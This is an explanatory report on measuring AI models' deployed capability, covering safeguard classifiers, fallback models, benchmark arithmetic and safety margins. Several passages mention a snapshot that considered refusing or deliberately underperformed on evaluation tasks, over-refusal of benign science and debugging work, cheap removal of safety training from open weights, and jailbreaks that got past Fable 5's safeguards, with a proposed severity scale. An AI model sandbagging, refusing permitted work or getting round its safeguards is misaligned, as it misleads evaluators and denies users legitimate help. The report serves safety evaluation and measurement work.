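# Measuring the deployed capability of AI systems

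## What separates trained, licensed and deployed capability?

The deployed capability of an AI system is what a given class of user can obtain from the running service on a given date, with its safeguards, tools and limits in place. It is often less than what the underlying model can do. A large language model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, which most people never use directly. They send text to a company's service, which adds filters, account checks, usage limits and sometimes a weaker model that replaces the main one. Tests often measure the model rather than the service, so a published score can be accurate and still differ a lot from what a customer gets.

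*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) distinguishes the decision about how capable an AI system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Public debate about releasing AI models mostly asks whether a developer should publish the weights or keep them behind an interface, a question that the paper argues combines the two decisions. The paper's three-tier scheme for the second decision is only a proposal, but the distinction also matters for measurement because each decision needs a different measure.

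### The path of a request

Suppose a security engineer wants a model to write a working exploit for a flaw in her own company's software, so that she can check whether a patch holds. Her message passes through about seven steps before she gets an answer, and each step can limit the help she receives. The details and order vary by service. Most of what follows comes from the documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

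The first check is the engineer's account level. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 model at three levels. The default was for secure coding, code review and patching. A level for verified defenders added vulnerability triage and malware analysis. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had stronger checks on the user, covered authorized penetration testing and exploit development. If the engineer has a default account, she is using the wrong product for her request. Under Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, someone must also enable reduced refusals for the request. OpenAI warns that approved users who leave this setting off get the standard refusals. Even for vetted users, OpenAI continues to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems.

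A classifier, which is a separate AI system, then screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results and files. A file the engineer attached could therefore trigger a block even if her message was harmless. Anthropic lists exploit generation among the requests that may trigger the cyber classifier, and directs people with a legitimate defensive purpose to a verification programme. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of a model that vetted partners get with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's developer documentation for Fable 5, *Refusals and fallback*, acknowledges that benign security, life-science and machine-learning work can also trigger the classifiers.

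Anthropic's apps and API handle flagged requests differently. By default, the apps re-run a flagged request on a less capable model, here Claude Opus 4.8, and label the answer. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, so later harmless requests also get the less capable model. Through the API, which programs use to call the model, a flagged request is refused unless a developer has already set up a fallback. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, flagged requests to GPT-5.3-Codex could go to GPT-5.2 instead, and affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a trusted-access programme.

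A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still decline because of its training. Anthropic distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, but both return the same stop reason, and a program has to read a category field to find out which classifier fired. A provider may also reduce the model's capability by quantising the weights (storing the numbers at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run), shortening the text the model can take in, or setting a lower reasoning effort. Providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

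The harness is the software around the weights that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. If the harness lets the engineer's model run code, the model can test an exploit and revise it when it fails, whereas in a bare chat window it has to guess what will work. Testers tend to have the better-equipped harness. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that most participants in the human-run biology trials worked with extended thinking, web search and research tools.

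A check can also trigger partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. But if they have configured a fallback and are streaming the reply, the weaker model continues from the partial text, so the answer comes from two models. Without streaming, the weaker model starts the answer over. If tools such as web search have already run on Anthropic's servers within the same request, the API returns the refusal without trying the fallback model.

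Usage limits apply last, but they also affect the earlier steps. Each model has its own rate limit, and if the fallback model has reached its limit, the user gets the refusal. The same request can therefore yield less at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

Hardly any of this applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. A host can monitor use, limit rates, revoke access and update safeguards, but Toh and Jain point out that none of these controls works on a downloaded copy. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but they are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The deployed capability of an open-weight model is therefore close to its trained capability for anyone with the hardware and skill.

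### Five kinds of capability

Five terms keep these things apart.

- Trained capability is what the weights can do under the best known prompting and tools, with safeguards off.
- Tested capability is what a model scored in one stated test set-up.
- Licensed capability is what a contract, an access programme or a government licence permits a given party to use.
- Deployed capability is what a given class of user can obtain from the running service on a given date, with its safeguards, tools and limits in place.
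- Used capability is the part of deployed capability that users draw on.

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 80 of 100 tasks with safeguards off. The service's classifier blocks 20 of those 80 for the public and none for vetted users. The terms of use forbid the public only 15 of the 20 blocked tasks, and the classifier blocks the other five by mistake. Vetted users have to switch their access on. Neither group asks the model to do everything it could do for them.

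| Tasks solved or permitted, out of the 80 (invented) | Public user | Vetted user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained capability | 80 | 80 |
| Licensed capability | 65 | 80 |
| Deployed capability | 60 | 80, or 60 with the control off |
| Used capability | 25 | 40 |

Tested capability has no row in the table because honest evaluators can report different scores for the same product. An evaluator with safeguards off reports 80, while one with an ordinary account reports 60, or 64 if an older model takes over the blocked requests and solves four of them.

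Used capability cannot exceed deployed capability, and deployed capability should not exceed trained capability if the testers did their work well. Licensed capability can be higher or lower than deployed capability. In the table it is higher than what the public gets, because the classifier also blocks permitted uses. It can be lower where no classifier enforces the terms of service. Anthropic's terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models when the company added classifiers to Fable 5 to enforce the ban. Without such classifiers, users can presumably get some of what the terms forbid.

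The table also shows why a figure for deployed capability needs to specify a user class, since 60 and 80 are both correct for different users. It needs to specify a task domain as well. Suppose 25 of the 100 tasks concern cybersecurity, and the model is blocked from 20 of these and fails the other five. The public then gets none of the security tasks and 60 of the other 75, or 80%, so the overall figure of 60% describes neither what a penetration tester gets nor what a web designer gets. Real services are also uneven across domains. Anthropic redirects biology questions that its classifiers flag from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own. For a public user with a flagged virology question, the release of the newer model changed little or nothing.

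The date matters because developers revise safeguards without changing the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. As the blogger Simon Willison recounted, its system card described a safeguard that would make the model less effective on requests about frontier AI development without notifying the user. After protests, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback, and the revised card is dated June 11. According to its own system card, the later Fable 5.1 permits finding vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 did not, so an undated statement about what "Fable" offers a security team is of little use.

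These are working definitions, and official vocabulary is still changing. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked the public for definitions of testing, evaluation and other AI measurement terms, with comments due by October 6. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published earlier that year, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A 2025 NIST glossary defines an "application" as a generative AI system that the institute can reach by API for testing. That is close to a deployed system, but NIST limits the definition to that document. The international network has agreed to define capability elicitation as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's abilities after training, to whatever level the purpose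 of the test requires. Among developers, Anthropic makes almost the same distinction as the one between trained and deployed capability. Its card contrasts Mythos 5 without safeguards, which reflects the model's "underlying capabilities", with Fable 5 as the general public uses it.

### What each figure is for

Assessing catastrophic risk requires the safeguards-off score, which indicates how much harm could follow if a thief copied the weights or an attacker got past the filters. Anthropic judges that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it does not believe that such states are making this a priority. Fable 5's score with its biology classifiers on is irrelevant to that scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's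 *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice at the large AI developers, focuses on "pre-mitigation risk" for a similar reason. One method it describes is to assess whether the main obstacles to an attack would remain even if the developer shared the model widely.

A safeguards-off score puts an upper bound on the harm a model could do only if the testers elicited its best performance. A low score can come from refusals or from a model that deliberately underperforms, and the Forum lists ruling out both as good practice. Anthropic ran its biology red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, and still observed it considering refusal or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks. The company thinks this did not affect its conclusions, but it did not directly compare the snapshot's performance with the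 final model's. A safeguards-off test therefore gives only a lower bound on trained capability, and how far that bound falls below the model's full capability depends on the effort put into elicitation.

Customers and economists need scores measured with safeguards on. A hospital choosing a research assistant gains nothing from a score it cannot reproduce with its own account. An economist who uses safeguards-off results to estimate the effect of AI on laboratory work will overstate the capability that laboratories could buy, probably most in the fields with the strictest filters. A buyer needs the score for its own access tier and mix of tasks, which a general average rarely provides.

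Licensed figures have a narrower use. They show how many organizations are approved to use a capability, which may be exactly what a lawyer or regulator wants to know. They don't show whether those organizations have enabled the control, whether their product supports it, or whether the model does the work well. OpenAI approves API projects and workspaces separately, and access still depends on the account, plan and product, so staff at an approved organization can still regularly get ordinary refusals.

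### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually reported as a single percentage. For a model behind classifiers, that percentage could represent several of these quantities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives an example. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and published two results: 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The first result fairly describes the service with fallback switched on, and the second describes it with fallback off. Neither measures the trained capability of Fable 5's weights, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts blocked questions as wrong.

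Evaluators can also score only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. This comes closer to measuring the capability of the weights, but the classifiers then determine which tasks count, and the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those excluded. Separating the answers by model also takes care. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event and not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5.

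The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on or off and why, and any attempts to bypass them. With these details, a reader can usually tell whether a score was measured with safeguards on or off. To read the score as deployed capability, the reader also needs to know the account's access tier, how the evaluators counted refusals and fallbacks, and the date of the run. The date matters because the developer can retune the classifiers as soon as the next day.

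## How do safeguards change the score a user gets?

Claude Fable 5 is a good case for measuring how safeguards change a score, because Anthropic also tested the same weights without safeguards, as Mythos 5. If both are evaluated on the same test under the same conditions, any difference between their scores beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

The Mythos 5 results in Anthropic's system card come from the model with no safeguards, but its users still have some safeguards in place. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned a separate programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A Glasswing partner with a virology question may therefore get less help than the published biology score suggests.

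### Where a flagged request goes

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In the apps, flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while the API refuses them unless the developer has opted in to fallback. In some interfaces, fallback can't be turned off.

A model's score can go from zero to that of a strong model depending on whether safeguards block flagged requests or pass them to another model. For its launch post, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on cyber tests in a mode that blocks flagged requests, and Fable 5 made no progress. In the system card, Anthropic writes that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests when fallback is on. Both statements are accurate, but they apply to accounts with different settings.

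### The arithmetic of a blended score

Let f be the share of tasks that the safeguards divert, a the share of the remaining tasks that the main model solves, and b the share of the diverted tasks that the fallback model solves. Then:

score with fallback = (1 − f) × a + f × b

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − f) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f × b, the points that the fallback model contributed. Since b cannot exceed 100%, f must be at least that difference. Since a cannot exceed 100% either, f can be at most 100% minus the second score. If an evaluator publishes both scores, readers can therefore calculate a range for the share of tasks diverted, even if the evaluator doesn't report one.

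Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond narrow its refusal rate to between 37.6% and 44.4%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% with fallback, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 55.56% without it. Fable 5 must have refused at least enough questions to account for the difference between the scores, and it can't have refused any of the 55.56% it answered correctly. On a set of 198 questions, that means between 75 and 88 refusals. If Fable 5 was as accurate on the questions it didn't refuse as Mythos 5 was on the whole set (94.1% in Anthropic's own test), it refused about 41%, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered about 92% of the refused questions correctly. A rate this high is consistent with Anthropic's decision in June to have Fable 5 fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry.

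Replacing b with c, the share of the diverted tasks that the main model would have solved itself, gives the score the model would get with no safeguards. Compared with that score, a user with fallback on loses f × (c − b), and a user with fallback off loses f × c. With fallback on, the loss is small whenever the two models are about equally good at the diverted tasks, however many tasks are diverted. On GPQA, Vals AI's blended score is less than a point below Anthropic's score for Mythos 5, which is within Vals AI's margin of error of about two points. Anthropic considers GPQA saturated (too easy to separate the best models) and plans to stop reporting it. A saturated test with fallback on is nearly useless for detecting safeguards, because the older model also gets nearly everything right.

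ProgramBench, the most extreme case, requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled binary. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this kind of task, so Anthropic reported no Fable 5 score. If the classifiers block everything, a user whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8 gets that model's score, 79–88% depending on the number of episodes, and a user without fallback gets zero. Mythos 5 scored 84–93%.

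### What the evaluators' figures imply

Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 before release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, which was used on about 8% of tasks. It published a single blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, and this put Fable 5 first on its leaderboard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a 5.7% gain over Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 scored about 61.4, or 3.5 points lower.

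If Opus 4.8 did as well on the diverted tasks as it does on average, it contributed about 5 of Fable 5's 64.9 points. Counting those tasks as failures would have left Fable 5 at about 60, below Opus 4.8 and roughly level with GPT-5.5, so its first place probably depended on having fallback switched on. This estimate is rough because some of the ten benchmarks don't score by simple percentages. If Fable 5's usual lead over Opus 4.8 also held on the flagged tasks, removing the safeguards would have added only about 0.3 points.

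The same reasoning can rule out safeguards as the main cause of a gap. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 9% of the questions falling back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. For fallback to explain the whole six-point gap, the unrestricted model would have to beat Opus 4.8 by about 67 percentage points on the flagged questions, but its overall lead in Anthropic's table is about nine points. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences in how the two organizations ran the test.

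Vals AI published more data for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor that Anthropic released on September 1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks in which a fallback model took part, and scores both with those tasks included and with them counted as failures. This is enough to work out how many tasks Fable 5.1 solved alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks on the command line, fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks. The two scores, 85.02% and 79.03%, correspond to 227 and 211 tasks solved. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 211 of the 244 tasks it did alone, and 16 of the other 23 were solved with help from an older model. On SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), fallback affected 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 it did alone, and 32 of the other 195 were solved with fallback.

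| Test and model | Share diverted | Solved alone | Solved with fallback | Blended score | Refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 (Vals AI) | 38–44%* | 89–100%* | 85–100%* | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 (Vals AI) | 8.6% | 86.5%* | 69.6%* | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 (Vals AI) | 74.4% | 41.8%* | 16.4%* | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 15%* or 35% | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% | not given |

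An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published figures.

The figures reported for the last row are inconsistent. Agents' Last Exam tests long professional tasks and is jointly led by UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund it. The Batch reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. By the first formula, these figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, or at most 17% allowing for rounding. Yet The Batch also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and at that share the combined rate would be 21.0%. The 35% may include tasks with a refusal that the evaluators did not class as diverted, or the figures may come from different runs. The combined score warrants some caution until the exam's organizers publish the counts.

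### Flagged tasks are not a random sample

Dropping the diverted tasks does not reveal the model's real ability, because the classifiers determined which tasks remained. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 42% on the 67 remaining tasks, nearly twice its blended score. Without safeguards, it might have solved none of the other 195 or all of them, so these figures are consistent with a trained capability anywhere between 10.7% and 85.1%. Few Terminal-Bench tasks were diverted, so the range there is much narrower, from 79.0% to 87.6%.

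Anthropic's June results on Terminal-Bench suggest that the flagged tasks differ from the others. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 took over. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's success rate on the other trials, it would have scored 86.9% had the flagged trials been a random sample and Opus 4.8 handled them at its usual rate. Under the same assumption about Fable 5, the actual score of 84.3% means Opus 4.8 succeeded on only about 70% of the trials it took over. Some of the shortfall could be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 distinct tasks and each model repeats them five times.

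If the shortfall is real, it may be because the flagged tasks are harder than average for any model, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when it picks up another model's half-finished work. Blocks in the middle of a task are common in some fields. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks, and on most of them, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Before the block, the median run of this kind had produced about 1,900 output tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and executed four commands. In 40% of these runs, the model had opened a .h5ad file, a common format for single-cell data. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback model so that users don't lose their progress.

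A third model can help separate the two causes. If it succeeds equally often on the flagged and unflagged tasks, difficulty is probably not the reason for the lower score. Agents' Last Exam allows this check because it compares Fable 5 with other models on both the unflagged tasks and the full set. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the unflagged tasks and 24.0% overall, which implies that it passed between 24% and 25% of the flagged ones. The tasks that Anthropic's classifiers flagged were therefore no harder than the others, at least for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's lower rate on them looks more like the effect of handing the work to a weaker model. This is only an indication, though, because the exam is small (version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks) and a handful of tasks can produce a gap of a few points.

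Anthropic could settle the question by publishing task-by-task results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same test. Outside evaluators can't do this without access to Mythos 5, but they could publish which tasks triggered fallback and how Opus 4.8 scores on those tasks when it starts them from scratch.

### Five per cent of what?

Published fallback rates for these models look inconsistent until one checks what each of them counts.

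| Rate | What it counts | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | User sessions, on average (Anthropic) | Fable 5 |
| About 8% | Tasks in the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Fable 5 |
| 2% | GDPval-AA tasks (Artificial Analysis) | Fable 5 |
| 20.9% | Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials (Anthropic) | Fable 5 |
| About 4% | Output tokens across the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Fable 5.1 |

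Part of the difference comes from subject matter. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the 2% for GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work that rarely involves viruses or exploits. In the wider index, most of the fallbacks came from science questions. Anthropic's figure covers early customer use, and presumably few of those customers were working on graduate-level chemistry.

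The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session, because a session can contain many requests and counts as a fallback session if any of them triggers a classifier. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of triggering one, a session of ten requests would involve fallback 4.9% of the time, and an agent's task of fifty requests 22% of the time. Real flags cluster by topic, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same classifier at the same setting can produce a low fallback rate for chat and a much higher one for long tasks.

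Counting tokens gives yet another result. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models served about 4% of output tokens. If Fable 5.1 does much of a task before an older model takes over, the tokens it has already written still count as its own. Fable 5.1 also writes about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 did on the same index. So the fall from 8% of tasks to 4% of tokens is not evidence that the safeguards diverted half as much work.

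None of these averages gives a particular user's fallback rate. Anthropic writes that in the 95% of sessions with no fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. That is probably true, and good news for most customers. But the average fallback rate would also be below 5% if one user in 25 met a fallback in every session and the other 24 never did. A molecular biologist in June was probably much closer to the first kind of user.

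### Scores that go out of date, and one that arrived late

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least twice after the June tests, and the changes went in opposite directions. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension, it had a new cyber classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the re-released Fable 5 scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss was in Observability, the part of the test that involves debugging from logs and metrics like those from live systems. The score there fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The Integration score fell by two points, and scores on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, hardly changed.

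Mercor found that the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, and it attributes the drop to this. The pattern supports that explanation, since a general loss of ability would probably have lowered the other results too. If the classifier explains the whole drop, the first formula implies that the safeguards sent at least an additional 19% of the Observability tasks to Opus 4.8, because each diverted task can turn at most one success into a failure. Fable 5 still led the benchmark, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

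In August Anthropic loosened the safeguards in another field, biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, with far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions. The 55.56% on GPQA therefore describes Fable 5 in June and should not be quoted as its current score with fallback off. A new test would probably give a considerably higher score, though the 85% reduction applies to biology, not chemistry.

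Evaluators also revise their tests. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June but listed it at 62 in September, after the index had adopted newer versions of several component benchmarks. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 on a later version of the index. Neither change is evidence about the effect of safeguards. To isolate that effect, an evaluator has to keep the test and the harness fixed and change only the safeguards. Mercor's comparison comes close to doing this.

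Safeguards can also change which model a buyer should choose. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch on the July release of Claude Opus 5, reports that the model addressed complaints about Fable 5, including its frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Since their coding scores were so close, a laboratory whose questions often triggered Fable 5's classifiers could easily have found Opus 5 more useful.

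A safeguard can also prevent a model from being scored. Anthropic required that it keep all prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate new attacks and false positives, though it promised not to train on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose abstract reasoning tests depend on keeping the questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms at launch, and other evaluators withheld proprietary prompts. As a result, Fable 5 initially had no scores on ARC Prize's verified tests, for a reason unrelated to how well it reasons. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but has no score for ARC-AGI-3.

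### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Before Fable 5, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had already argued on safety grounds for publishing two sets of results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They want results from before mitigation (any safety measure applied to a model) to show the worst case, and results from after it to show whether the safeguards work, including under attack.

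They mainly argue that either set alone can mislead. A model may look safe after mitigation only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case its result is no evidence that the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor. A regulator can also learn little from strong safeguards about how bad a failure would be if nobody has measured what the model can do without them.

They illustrated this with four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, so a comparison on knowledge alone would have ranked them together, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer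 than 15%. The example supports the method but not a verdict on any of the four models, because the thresholds used to label models as risky were, as they acknowledge, arbitrary.

Among the developers they reviewed in 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave results from both before and after mitigation. Anthropic gave only results from before mitigation, and Google only results from after it. Bowen and colleagues asked developers to publish both, and at least to disclose whether a model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. They also wanted government institutes to have access to unmitigated models so that someone outside the company could check.

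Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Its card for Opus 4.8 reports that, without safeguards, the model had somewhat more cyber capability than Opus 4.7, and that with safeguards the two were about the same. The Fable 5 card names the configuration used for each result, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again covers one model in two forms with different safeguards.

In the main table of capability results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only four of the 26 rows give scores for both models. These rows cover two versions of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, and OSWorld, a test of computer use. On three of the four, the scores differ by half a point or less. The table has no Fable 5 scores for the biology and health benchmarks, where the June classifiers were most likely to make a difference. On HealthBench Professional, Mythos 5 scored 66.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%. On the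 hard questions of BioMysteryBench, they scored 46.1% and 40%. A doctor or biologist using Fable 5 in June would have got performance between those of the two models, probably closer to the lower one if the classifiers triggered often. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly warned that the public would not necessarily get the launch benchmark scores.

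The proposal from Bowen and colleagues also needs some adjustment before it can measure deployed capability. Their post-mitigation results cover dangerous requests, where a refusal counts as a success. Customers with harmless requests want to know how often the safeguards interfere, so a measure for them should count refusals as failures. A model like Fable 5 also has no single post-mitigation score, because the result depends on whether fallback is on.

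Evaluators have begun to report fallback in their results. Artificial Analysis now includes the fallback setting in the model's name, and its comparison page *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists "Default Fallback" next to the reasoning effort. Vals AI's format for Fable 5.1 is more useful because it gives both scores and the number of tasks affected. This takes almost no extra work, since a single run with fallback on yields all three figures if the evaluator keeps the logs.

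## How is the strength of a safeguard measured?

A classifier that blocks a task does not remove the model's ability to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack on a software flaw) under its standard safeguards, and 92% under the relaxed safeguards that OpenAI applies to vetted defenders.

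A determined misuser with an ordinary account can therefore reach a level of capability between the safeguards-on and safeguards-off scores. The upper end may be a little above 92% here, because vetted defenders still face some safeguards. Testers can measure the upper end directly by switching the classifiers off. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

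Where a misuser falls in that range depends on how many of the blocked tasks a bypass opens and how much of its ability the model keeps during the bypass. In a hypothetical case where a bypass opened half of the blocked exploit tasks and the model did them at four-fifths of its usual success rate, the misuser would complete about 38% of the tasks. A measure of a safeguard's strength has to account for both quantities and for the burden on everyone else.

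### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these probably benign requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and, for now, "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and exploit development. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of this group but blocks a large fraction of it as part of the margin. The classifiers should allow benign work, such as debugging and patching, and any blocks there are probably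 false positives.

The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers, for 10,000 security requests of which 100 are harmful.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Benign requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 99 | 990 |
| Benign share of all blocked requests | 52% | 91% |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and 891 more benign ones, or 99 benign requests for each harmful one. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, it would stop about 1,000 more benign requests for each additional harmful one. That could still be justified if a missed request might help someone attack a power grid, but it would be hard to justify if the request only reveals a flaw that any scanner would find.

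Anthropic adjusted this trade-off in June, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and their report led to the government's export-control order. It trained a new classifier, announced on June 30, that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company writes that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more benign coding and debugging requests, but it gives a figure only for the benefit. The drop that Mercor measured on debugging tasks comes closest to an outside estimate of this drawback. The 99% figure also describes only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported.

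### How serious is a bypass?

Two bypasses (usually called jailbreaks) can succeed equally often but differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it unblocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 bypass reported by June 30 to be minor.

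The Amazon report was the main test of that view. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic checked weaker models, it found that several of them, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find these flaws too. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

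This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and comparing the reported results would not show whether it does. Results also depend on the prompt, because a model finds a flaw more easily when directed to the right piece of code, and Anthropic's post does not describe the prompts it used.

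Outside opinion partly supported Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that some cybersecurity and AI experts saw no sign in the research that anyone had reached dangerous new capabilities through Fable 5. But one outsider, the security expert Katie Moussouris, read a copy of bypass research that Anthropic had given her. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote on June 26 that the exact severity remained contested.

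The industry had no agreed scale for severity, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic is drafting one based on four criteria, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
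| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn the bypass into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in handling language models. A bypass could be very hard to use and still produce something that impresses a professional attacker.

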